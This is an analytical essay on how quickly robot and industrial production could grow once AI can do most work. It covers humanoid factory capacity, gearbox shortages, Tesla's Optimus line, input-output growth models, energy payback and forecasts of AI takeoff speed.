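Quadruped production doubles every ten months, or grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that yearly factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, so production would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give a slightly wider range of five to eight months for quadrupeds, and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

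The comparison with war could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A robot that could do most manual work would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors would put in more money. But a robot company can't order car factories to make robots, the way wartime governments could order them to make tanks.

### Six months or two years

A manufacturer can't raise output much above the present trend until new factories open. Besides a building, a new factory needs engineers to install precision machines, check that they are accurate enough, develop the production process and train the workers.

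Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, although 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford, for example, took eight to ten months to switch a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

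They estimate the floor space from RoboFab, a factory owned by the American humanoid maker Agility. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and aims to make 10,000 robots a year, but the estimate uses 6,000 in case that target is overstated. That is nearly one robot a year per square metre, so making ten million humanoids a year would need about ten square kilometres of floor, or roughly 20 very large factories. About 40,000 people could build the factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

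RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so this density is still hypothetical. But car factories make about as many vehicles per square metre, so the guess is reasonable. If it is right, neither the land nor the workforce would be hard to find, since many car companies already employ more than 120,000 people. The delay comes from the months of construction and installation before the first robot is finished.

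### The gearbox in every joint

New factories would also need parts, most of which are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest part is the reducer, the precision gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy joint. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers.

There are three main types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in joints such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, also called harmonic reducers, use a gear that flexes, and are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Dividing the world's yearly output of each type by the number in one humanoid gives a ceiling on how many humanoids factories could make:

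| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Ceiling on humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

A robot needs all three, so the lowest figure, 500,000 robots a year, is the limit. That is about 30 times the output of 2025. The true limit on present supply is lower, because this calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes to humanoids, and makers of industrial arms and other machines will keep buying reducers too. More dexterous robots would lower the limit further. If the industry copied the many small motors in the hands of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. But robots for warehouse work may not need such hands, and better software can sometimes make up for a simple gripper.

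Other parts besides reducers would also run short. Denain and Rivière estimate that the supply of torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, as would the supply of high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's angle. The limit for one kind of precision screw is 1.5 million. These are probably underestimates, since manufacturers publish little about their output. Still, a manufacturer that solved the reducer shortage might soon run short of encoders.

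Companies can make more reducers. Making them requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but not the clean rooms of a chip factory. Laifual (2026), a Chinese maker of strain wave reducers, raised its capacity from 39,600 a month at the end of 2025 to 64,800 in July 2026, and aims to reach 80,000 a month by the end of the year. At 12 reducers per robot, Laifual alone could then supply enough for 80,000 humanoids a year. Demand is keeping up. At the end of July, Laifual had unfilled orders for over 400,000 reducers, about six months' output.

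Growth can be much slower elsewhere. The Japanese company Nabtesco began building a new plant for cycloidal reducers in autumn 2022. It expected to finish the building within a year but not to reach full capacity until 2026, according to Industrieanzeiger's *Nabtesco*. The plant was meant to double the company's capacity to 2 million reducers a year, the number Denain and Rivière count for the whole world. Their cycloidal ceiling may therefore already be too low, though the planetary one would still limit humanoids to 500,000.

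Some suppliers expect far faster growth. The Shanghai company EYOU sold 95,000 complete joints, each with its own motor and reducer, in 2025 and expected to ship over a million in 2026 (Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026)). That is about as many as all the humanoids made in 2026 would need, at 20 joints each, so EYOU must expect to supply almost the whole humanoid industry or to sell many of the joints for other kinds of robot. Such suppliers probably aren't typical, because companies with tenfold growth to announce are the most likely to talk to reporters at a trade show.

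### If demand jumped at the end of 2027

Denain and Rivière combine all this in a scenario in which robots become good enough for most manual work at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production will be about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months. Counterpoint's latest figures fit this fairly well. Shipments are 16,000 a quarter, or 64,000 a year, and would reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027 if they doubled every ten months.

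Based on the wartime cases, production could increase enormously from there. Doubling every nine months means multiplying by 2.5 a year, and a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times would raise that to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, production would be 44 to 170 times as high, or 9 to 34 million robots a year, which Denain and Rivière round to 10 to 30 million.

Their estimate from factories and parts is lower, mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. They expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. For the end of 2030 they conclude:

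| Humanoids per year | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and new factories open on time |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands |

Even the lowest of these is about three times what market researchers expect. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million. Neither forecast appears to assume a sudden jump in ability.

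Production of other machines could grow faster. Drone makers depend less on specialized factories and could produce 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without reaching any hard limit. Many jobs don't need a humanoid, and a wheeled robot with two arms wouldn't need the reducers that go in a humanoid's legs.

Still, the robot workforce would be small in 2030 even if production were high by then. If humanoid production grew steadily from 200,000 to 10 million a year, factories would make about 7.5 million robots over the three years. Billions of people do physical work, so there would be fewer than one robot for every 200 workers. If each robot ran day and night and did the work of three people, together they would add around 1% to the world's manual labour.

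### Tesla's million a year

Tesla's plans are far more ambitious than the scenario. It stopped making two of its car models at its factory in Fremont, California, and used the space for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Workers removed the old lines in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that "early production" had begun and that most of a line capable of making a million robots a year was in place (Owens 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

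Production of those two models ended in early 2026 (iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides*, 2026), so the conversion took less than ten months. This fits Denain and Rivière's range for existing plants. But a factory makes its first robots long before it reaches full output. Tesla aims for 20,000 robots a week, or 1.04 million a year. Musk expects reaching that rate to take "probably at least a year, maybe a little longer" and warned of a slow and bumpy start (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Reverses After-Hours Gains As Tesla Cuts Full-Year Capex Guidance*, 2026).

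If Tesla met its target at the end of 2027, it would make five times as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world by then. At six planetary reducers per robot, Tesla would need 6.2 million a year, twice the world's present output. That doesn't make the target impossible, because Tesla makes many of its own parts. According to a transcript of an investor call published by AllMind, Musk said that a car company can buy wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers but that "with Optimus, there is no supply chain". Tesla would therefore have to build the capacity to make its own reducers, or help its suppliers build it, but it wouldn't have to outbid other companies for the world's existing supply.

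This also reveals a weakness in Denain and Rivière's ceilings, which treat the world's supply of each part as a single pool. A supplier can't necessarily switch a reducer line from an industrial arm to Optimus, since the parts have to fit a particular design. Politics can also restrict supply. Tesla's motors need rare-earth magnets, which the company has had trouble getting from China.

Tesla's record is a reason to doubt the date. In January 2025 Musk promised 10,000 robots that year, and a year later reported having "several hundred", according to International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026). The same article cites supply-chain reports that Tesla planned to make 1,000 a week by the end of September 2026 and 2,500 a week by the end of the year. Tesla hasn't said how many it is making. At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December,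 Musk predicted useful robots at scale around the last quarter of 2027 but didn't say Tesla would make a million that year (Infobae, *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos*, 2026).

Demand for the robots is also uncertain. In November 2026 the warehouse company GXO agreed to use up to 1,000 humanoids from the American maker Apptronik over four years, if trials go well (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). At Tesla's target rate, Fremont would make that many in under nine hours. The scenario's jump in demand hasn't happened. Until the robots can do more, a lack of useful work for them may limit production before a shortage of reducers does.

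### Growth with better managers

Some people expect much faster growth even with humans in charge. Todd suggests in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that converted car factories could make about a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. To reach that in five years from 10,000 a year, production would have to grow tenfold every year. Todd also expects robots to get much cheaper. If each doubling of production cut the cost by 20%, a $100,000 robot would cost about $11,000 after ten doublings.

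A reply in *How quickly could robots scale up*, an online discussion of the essay, argues that early profit margins of 90 to 99% would give companies a huge incentive to expand. But it accepts that industry didn't quite grow tenfold a year even in the Second World War, when incentives and coordination were probably stronger. Production of synthetic rubber, Denain and Rivière's fastest case, grew 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, 10,000 robots a year would become about 22 million after five years, far short of a billion.

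Denain and Rivière deliberately leave two things out of their estimates, which could therefore be too low. One is robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after factories have made many capable ones. The other is management by a very capable AI, which could design simpler parts, find faults sooner and coordinate thousands of suppliers at once.

There is little evidence on how much time this would save. A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* notes that SpaceX seems to have moved about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin, though both build rockets and presumably face similar physical obstacles. The companies differ in more than their management, so this is only weak evidence. The commenter also guesses that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Starting from 200,000 a year, production would have to double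 every month. Even the fastest Chinese factory takes six months to build, so nearly all the growth would have to come from converting existing plants in weeks, or from ways of building that nobody has tried.

Fremont gives a better idea of which delays an AI manager could shorten. Removing the old lines took a month and a half and the whole conversion took less than ten months, but Tesla expects to need at least another year to bring the new line to full speed. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, nearly all of them new, and engineers have to get each one right first. They will spend much of that year finding out why parts fail and deciding what to change. An AI could speed up that work, but the replacement parts would still have to be made and tested.

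## An economy of machines that build machines

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the robot factories. If robots could do that work too, each batch of robots would help make the next, and the size of the human workforce would no longer limit production. This is the feedback loop behind the industrial explosion. Forethought expects that many factories would each make parts for machines that make other machines, and that together they could reproduce all of the factories and machines, so no single robot would need to be able to copy itself.

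The speed of the loop depends on how long that collection takes to double. Forethought tentatively estimates that doubling would take about a year at first, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. By comparison, it says the number of robots worldwide took six years to double most recently.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought's main estimate compares what factories are worth with the value they add each year, which is what their products sell for minus what they pay other companies for materials and services. A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year can pay for another like it in one year.

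Forethought gives the physical capital of US manufacturing in 2022 as $5.4 billion and its value added as $2.6 billion. Both figures should be in trillions, since *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), a table in the Economic Report of the President, puts the value added at $2,684.5 billion. The error doesn't affect the ratio, which gives a payback time of about two years. If new factories started work at once and helped to pay for the next ones, the capital stock would double in about 17 months. Wear and construction time would lengthen the doubling time, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

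Forethought gets the doubling time down from two years to one mainly by arguing that AI managers could shorten it by a factor of two to four. That factor is a guess, based partly on the differences between average and top firms, which Forethought also used to estimate the gains from AI-directed human labour. It also expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers.

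The second estimate, to which Forethought gives less weight, is of how soon a humanoid could earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with expert AI control, perhaps do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That leaves out most of the cost of new factories. Suppose a company normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years of production. If the number of robots and factories has to double in one year, that year's robots must cover the whole cost, so the factory cost per robot is ten times as high. Forethought judges that this stops being a problem at a doubling time of about two years. It says a robot earns six times as much in two years as in five months, when the correct figure is 4.8. Its conclusion is still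 cautious, because the doubling time would need to be that long only if factory costs made up the entire price of a robot. If they made up a fifth, about 13 months would be enough.

Forethought then shortens the estimate to about a year or less, because AI could take over design and management work that might account for half the cost of a robot. But in the appendix, it concludes that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years", so the one-year estimate is evidently not firm.

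Today's robots would take much longer to pay for themselves. At the pace of the Kuavo humanoids in the bearing factory, a robot that never stopped would do the work of 1.2 people, not six. A $100,000 robot would then need 25 months to earn back its cost, before counting any new factories.

### From two industries to 402

A robot factory buys steel, the steelworks buys electricity, and the power station is made partly of steel. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for these connections using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

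The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Suppose an economy has 300 identical machines and only two industries. In the steelworks, each machine makes one tonne of steel a year. In the workshop, each machine can turn two tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. The growth rate depends on how the owner divides the machines:

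| Machines in steelworks | Machines in workshop | Steel made | New machines | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 150 tonnes | 75 | 25% |
| 200 | 100 | 200 tonnes | 100 | 33% |
| 250 | 50 | 250 tonnes | 50 | 17% |

The second division is the best possible, because the steelworks makes exactly as much steel as the workshop can use. If the owner keeps to that ratio, the economy grows by a third each year and doubles in 2.4 years. If the machines ran for three shifts a day instead of one, the 300 machines would make 300 more in a year, doubling the economy. If the owner went back to one shift and sold half the new machines to pay for consumer goods, doubling would take 4.5 years.

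With hundreds of industries, a computer looks for the mix of outputs that grows fastest while satisfying one equation for each product:

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × amount held as equipment

Here g is the growth rate. In the example, nothing wears out. The economy makes 200 tonnes of steel and uses all of it, and it makes 100 machines, a third of the 300 it has.

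Binder applied this method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, and replaced the workers with robots and computers. If the economy reinvested everything, its output would double roughly every year. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If people consumed half the output and reinvested the rest, it would double every 20 months.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them. The economists Trammell and Korinek also conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research.

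The cost of robots has little effect on how long the economy takes to double. Binder assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour around the clock, so it pays for itself in six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first of Binder's more technical essays, also considers a case where robots and computing cost ten times as much. The economy then doubles in just over two years, even if factories keep their present hours. Robots and chips are a small part of what the economy has to build, which also includes power stations, mines and steelworks.

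Working hours matter more. *Part 1* compares factories running at the rate they could reach in an emergency with factories that never stop. Both cases below include costlier mining and average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings:

| | Emergency rate | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Everything reinvested | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output consumed | 26 months | 15 months |

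These figures are based on the production methods of 2017, which engineers chose when labour was expensive. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* examines what would happen if companies chose existing methods to suit cheap robots. They could do without offices, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less equipment. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with equipment, which has more than halved the rate at which its equipment could reproduce itself if labour were free. Binder's central estimate with these changes is a doubling time of four to eight months, though he is unsure how far companies could cut the cost of equipment.

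### A slower start

Those doubling times assume an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast. Suppose 210 of the 300 machines in the example can only make clothes, which leaves 60 in the steelworks and 30 in the workshop. The economy then grows by only 10% in the first year. It takes about five years to double and a little over three more to double again, and it approaches the maximum rate only when the clothing machines are a small share of the total.

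Binder models the same transition with 71 industries and finds a similar pattern. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, because it is already a large industry and takes a lot of equipment to expand. It would double again in another two years. Production of machinery and metals could double within months, because the economy makes little of either compared with what fast growth needs. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. That is faster than the growth Denain and Rivière expect while people run the factories.

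Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. More people might work in factories during the boom.

The model may be too optimistic about the first year or two, since it assumes that companies already know how to automate everything and start investing immediately. But it starts from today's economy. If AGI arrived after several more years of investment in robots and power stations, less would need to be built during the transition.

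### Why the doublings could get shorter

Manufacturers usually make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. If robots and the factories that build them became twice as cheap to make, the same output would buy twice as many, and the number of robots and factories might double in half the time. Forethought collected published estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve: 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the whole economy. The last figure counts doublings of cumulative research spending rather than production, so it applies to robots only if research grows as fast as the robots do.

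If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, the economy grows as follows:

| Doublings | Time for each | Total time so far | Size (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 years | 8 |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 years | 64 |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 years | 512 |
| 10 to 12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 years | 4,096 |

Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, or six years. By then the economy would have doubled infinitely many times, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to slow it down first. The total would be two years if costs halved after every doubling, and ten if they halved after every five.

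Forethought estimates how far growth could go before reaching one such limit, the supply of sunlight. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the Earth. If 5% of that powered robots using 100 watts each, about as much as a human body, it could run 10¹⁴ robots. That is a billion times the 100,000 humanoids Forethought assumes at the start, or about 30 doublings. On the schedule above, the economy would complete them about two days before the end of the sixth year, and the last three would take about 17 hours each.

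Nobody could build a factory in 17 hours with anything like present methods, which is the main weakness of this calculation. It treats cost as the only thing that determines how fast machines multiply. *Part 3* gives a simple formula for what happens when each new machine also has to wait before it starts work:

g = k × e^(−gτ)

Here k is the growth rate without any delay, τ is the delay in years, and g is the rate the economy actually reaches. The delay has a small effect on slow growth and a very large one on fast growth:

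| Growth rate without delay | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
| k = 10 | 25 days | 3.1 months |

Making the machines ten times as productive makes the economy grow less than four times as fast. If the construction delay never shortened, growth would still speed up, but the doublings would no longer converge on a single date. How sharply growth accelerates therefore depends on whether construction times fall as quickly as costs. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and *Part 1* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could put up large buildings in three to six months. Cutting this to days would probably require different kinds of factory.

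### Flies, rats and very small machines

Animals show how quickly complicated things can reproduce. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. According to the forum version of Forethought's note, one pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats double in about six weeks in good conditions. Some bacteria are faster, but Forethought prefers to compare robots to animals with brains, since machines that rebuilt an economy would have to carry out complicated instructions. It concludes that days or weeks is about as fast as robots could ever double.

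One commenter objects that evolution hasn't necessarily found the fastest possible design, so machines might reproduce faster than flies. That is right, but flies also have an easier job. They eat food that other organisms have grown, whereas a machine economy has to collect its own energy, refine its own metals, and make its own furnaces and computer chips. Flies show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could grow.

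In the last stage of an industrial explosion, which Forethought calls nanotechnology, very small machines build a wide range of structures. The argument resembles the one behind Hanson's millimetre-tall workers. Small machines have less distance to move and more surface area, relative to their weight, for taking in materials.

A commenter on *Part 3* estimated how quickly a machine shop that makes its own machines could double. At normal size, with human staff, it would take about a year. If it ran around the clock with shorter-lived equipment, and everything in it were a fifth of the size, it would take about five weeks. The small machines would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. The estimate is rough because ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way when they shrink.

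Some commenters think a superintelligence would skip large robots and go straight to nanotechnology, perhaps after a few days in one laboratory. If developing nanotechnology took many rounds of experiments, large robots would still be useful in the meantime.

### Energy payback

Any source of energy has to produce enough to make its own replacement. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't double in less than about a week, even if nothing else limited its growth. A commenter on Forethought's note argues that this constraint would make a solar-powered economy take much longer than days or weeks to double.

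*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that the objection is a good one for today's solar panels. In an economy that ran entirely on electricity from large solar farms, power generation would have a payback time of about 1.6 years. The economy as a whole would take about 17 months to double, compared with seven months if it used fossil fuels.

But panels could be made with much less material. Most of it is there to help them survive outdoors for 25 years, which is wasteful when the economy will be many times larger in five years. *Part 4* describes a panel designed to last one year, a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. Counting the factories that make it and the delays in building them, it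 could double in about 16 days.

Nobody has built this system. It relies on a type of solar cell that isn't yet in large-scale production and a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The design also covers only the energy supply. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains and could well take longer to double. Still, the proposed system shows that a payback time of a year or more is due to present designs, not physics.

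Very small machines would face the same problem. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would need batteries and cables much like ordinary ones, and *Part 4* concludes that their energy supply would still take weeks to double. Only machines that used power where they collected it might double in days.

### Oil and metals

According to *Part 1*, building the equipment for an economy four times the present size, only two doublings away, would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder expects a growing economy to switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power. At today's costs, the switch would slow growth, making the doubling time closer to two years than one.

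Metals are less of a problem at first. Copper is the one to watch, because miners have already used up much of the best ore. As the ore gets poorer, they have to process more rock for each tonne of metal:

| Size of economy (today = 1) | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even tripling its costs would hardly slow the economy. Manufacturers could also replace copper with aluminium in most wiring. Aluminium conducts less well, but it is so light that a cable carrying the same current weighs half as much.

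Demand might well push up raw material prices sharply while mines expanded, but this would only delay growth, and the input-output tables already include the machines and energy needed to extract more. The estimates become unreliable beyond about ten times the size of today's economy. At concentrations below roughly 0.1%, copper is mostly locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, so the 30 doublings in Forethought's calculation would depend on replacing copper in nearly all its uses.

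### Parts too small for the table

A table of 402 industries can miss a shortage of one essential product. Reducers, the gearboxes that limit humanoid production today, are a tiny part of the machinery industry, so in the model their supply grows along with everything else.

Commenters on *Part 1* raise the same worry about advanced chips, which take a long time to make and depend on a few very complicated machines. Binder replies that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that companies can make up for long delays by building more capacity. He concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry.

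Binder's answer is more convincing for an economy that has been growing quickly for years than for the first few doublings. Manufacturers can plan for a fixed delay once the chip industry is large enough. Before then, they can't start using a machine that isn't finished, however much they spend. The shortage of chips might also be much worse than Binder assumes if AI workers need more computing. He assumes that one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. That figure relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

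### The tasks that need hands

An automated economy wouldn't need every human job. If its purpose were to build more machines, it could manage without waiters, babysitters and most lawyers. Binder calculated which occupations it would need, and used a US database of work activities to divide their tasks by what a machine would have to do:

| Kind of task | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| No longer needed, or possible for a remote worker | about 53% |
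| Operating vehicles and machines, such as cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving about and handling things | 33% |

Over half the work can therefore be done without a body. Much of it is data collection, paperwork and coordination. The next two kinds of work need sensors and a connection to the controls, but not hands.

Of the third that does need hands, about half is factory work, which engineers can arrange to suit machines. About 32% is outdoor work such as construction, and the remaining 18% is installation, maintenance and repair. That 18% is about 6% of all the work, and it includes the jobs where Brooks's argument about touch is most convincing, such as connecting a plug behind a panel.

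This division is based on judging written descriptions of tasks, not on testing robots. Construction is probably the least certain part, because Binder hasn't gone through it task by task and infers that robots could do it mostly because the pieces are large and the work is coarse.

If a few tasks stayed manual, people could still do them. Suppose machines do 19 of every 20 hours of work. The people who used to do those 19 hours can move to the remaining task, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. That is more than four doublings, which would give engineers several years to automate the last task or design it out of the product. This estimate assumes that people would move to the remaining task and learn it quickly enough.

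The economists Jones and Tonetti show why the last tasks matter so much in the long run. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, about 87% of US productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. The tasks left unautomated would have held back production, however good the machines got at the others. An industrial explosion would hit the same limit if automation stopped at 95%, but only after the 20-fold growth.

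### Would AGI bring capable robots?

All these estimates assume that an AI able to do people's cognitive work could also operate robots well. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that intelligence alone isn't enough. Robot developers have far less training data than developers of language models, and can't test a new control program entirely in simulation. Robots also need better hardware. Researchers are working on artificial skin and muscles, but simulation can't fully replace testing how a new material wears over a month of hard use.

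A reader replies that a very capable AI wouldn't need years of robotics research. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot remotely after some hours of practice, and an AI produced by an intelligence explosion should be able to do the same. Binder similarly argues that an AGI able to do all remote work would already have the skills to control a robot, because remote work already includes flying drones and operating machinery.

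The reply is strong on control. It doesn't help with tasks that no existing robot can do even with an expert operator, and remote operators are slow. But slowness would hurt the industrial explosion less than one might expect. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed is roughly equivalent to one that costs five times as much, and in Binder's model even a tenfold increase in cost leaves the economy doubling in about two years. A factory could put several slow robots around one expensive machine if there were room and the job could be divided.

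Frequent breakdowns or mistakes would be worse, because each one would create more of the repair work that is hardest for robots. Inference Magazine's objection therefore seems a better argument for an initial delay of some years than for slow growth afterwards.

### Whether anyone would stop it

Governments might forbid much of this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine arguments against the idea that AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and one of them is regulation. Binder answers that rules would slow the build-out but that someone would always allow it. Companies would build in another American state if one banned the robots. If the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years earlier would produce four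 times as much.

This is a good reason to doubt that a ban in one country would hold for long. It is a weaker reason to doubt an agreement among the few countries that can make advanced chips, because a country that wanted to break the agreement would first have to develop that industry itself. Ordinary delays could also slow growth without any government deciding to stop it. If permits added a year to building every factory and power station, growth would slow everywhere that required them.

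Owners would also have to want the growth. A commenter on *Part 1* asks who would buy a new car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could support at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on military competition, or on owners who wanted to keep up with one another. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because an input-output table records what industries need to grow, not what governments and owners will choose to do.

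## Takeoff forecasts when thinking speeds up and matter does not

Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, but the estimate doesn't cover when that growth would start. People who expect AGI in the same year can disagree by decades about when it will change the physical world, largely because they make different assumptions about experiments, chips and factories.

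Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, thinks different expectations about takeoff speed explain most of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. These days, even people who doubt the danger often expect AGI within five or ten years. Cotra suspects that many of them also expect AGI to take a very long time to transform anything outside the computer.

### Years of progress per calendar year

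Cotra starts from the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all of these researchers' intellectual work, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, each field would make in each calendar year after that. An answer of five for robotics would mean that robots improve as much in one year as they used to in five.

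On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly improves. The AI then needs only months, weeks or even days to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

In the slow view, AI also improves AI ever faster, but this feedback loop starts only when machines can make the chips, power and everything else that AI runs on. Physical signs of takeoff therefore appear before AI can do all of science. Such a takeoff is slow only by comparison, since the world still becomes unrecognisable within years.

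Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extinction risk expect no takeoff. They think automated research will make progress modestly faster, or just prevent a slowdown that would otherwise happen.

Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder version of it, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer than it would with a stricter definition.

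The yardstick measures how good technology is, not how much of it there is. A laboratory that makes one excellent battery has advanced battery technology, even if no car uses that battery yet. A country could therefore make 20 years of progress in one year and still have very few robots.

### What happens to a project when thinking takes almost no time

Suppose a project takes 250 weeks. Researchers spend 200 weeks thinking (including designing, planning and analysing results) and 50 weeks waiting for 50 experiments that each last a week. If an AI does the thinking 1,000 times faster, the 200 weeks shrink to about a day and a half, but the experiments still take 50 weeks, so the whole project is only about five times faster.

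The general formula, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of time spent on physical waiting, and s is how many times faster the thinking gets. With w = 0.2 and s = 1,000, the speed-up is 4.98. Thinking a million times faster would bring it very close to 5, and no amount of faster thinking could take it past that. Most of the gain comes early, since thinking ten times faster already makes the project 3.6 times faster.

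The answer changes a lot if the AI needs fewer experiments or can run several at once:

| Experiments | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| All 50, one after another | 50.2 weeks | 5 times |
| All 50, in ten batches of five | 10.2 weeks | 25 times |
| Only ten needed, one after another | 10.2 weeks | 25 times |
| Only ten needed, in two batches of five | 2.2 weeks | 114 times |
| One, which works | 1.2 weeks | 208 times |

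Running five experiments at once takes five times as much equipment, but the AI can reduce the number of experiments it needs just by thinking better, which takes it almost no time. Even if it had to think ten times as much to choose the ten best experiments, it would finish in 12 weeks, 21 times faster than people. This is the best argument that very fast thinking matters even when physical processes are slow.

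If every project in a field sped up fivefold, the field would make about five years of progress per year on Cotra's yardstick. On the fast view, two centuries of progress would happen in six months. That is 400 times the old pace, so a 250-week project would have to finish in about four and a half days. If each experiment takes a week, the AI couldn't finish that soon even if it got everything right the first time. It would have to shorten the experiments or replace them with simulation. Running many more projects side by side would also help, except where one project needs another's results.

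Some of the delay in physical work comes from waiting for people. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes ENPIRE, software from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs real robots through the same loop of experimenting and acting that AI agents follow on a computer. Clark calls the loop crude. It can remove the wait for an engineer between trials, but not the time the robot arm takes to move.

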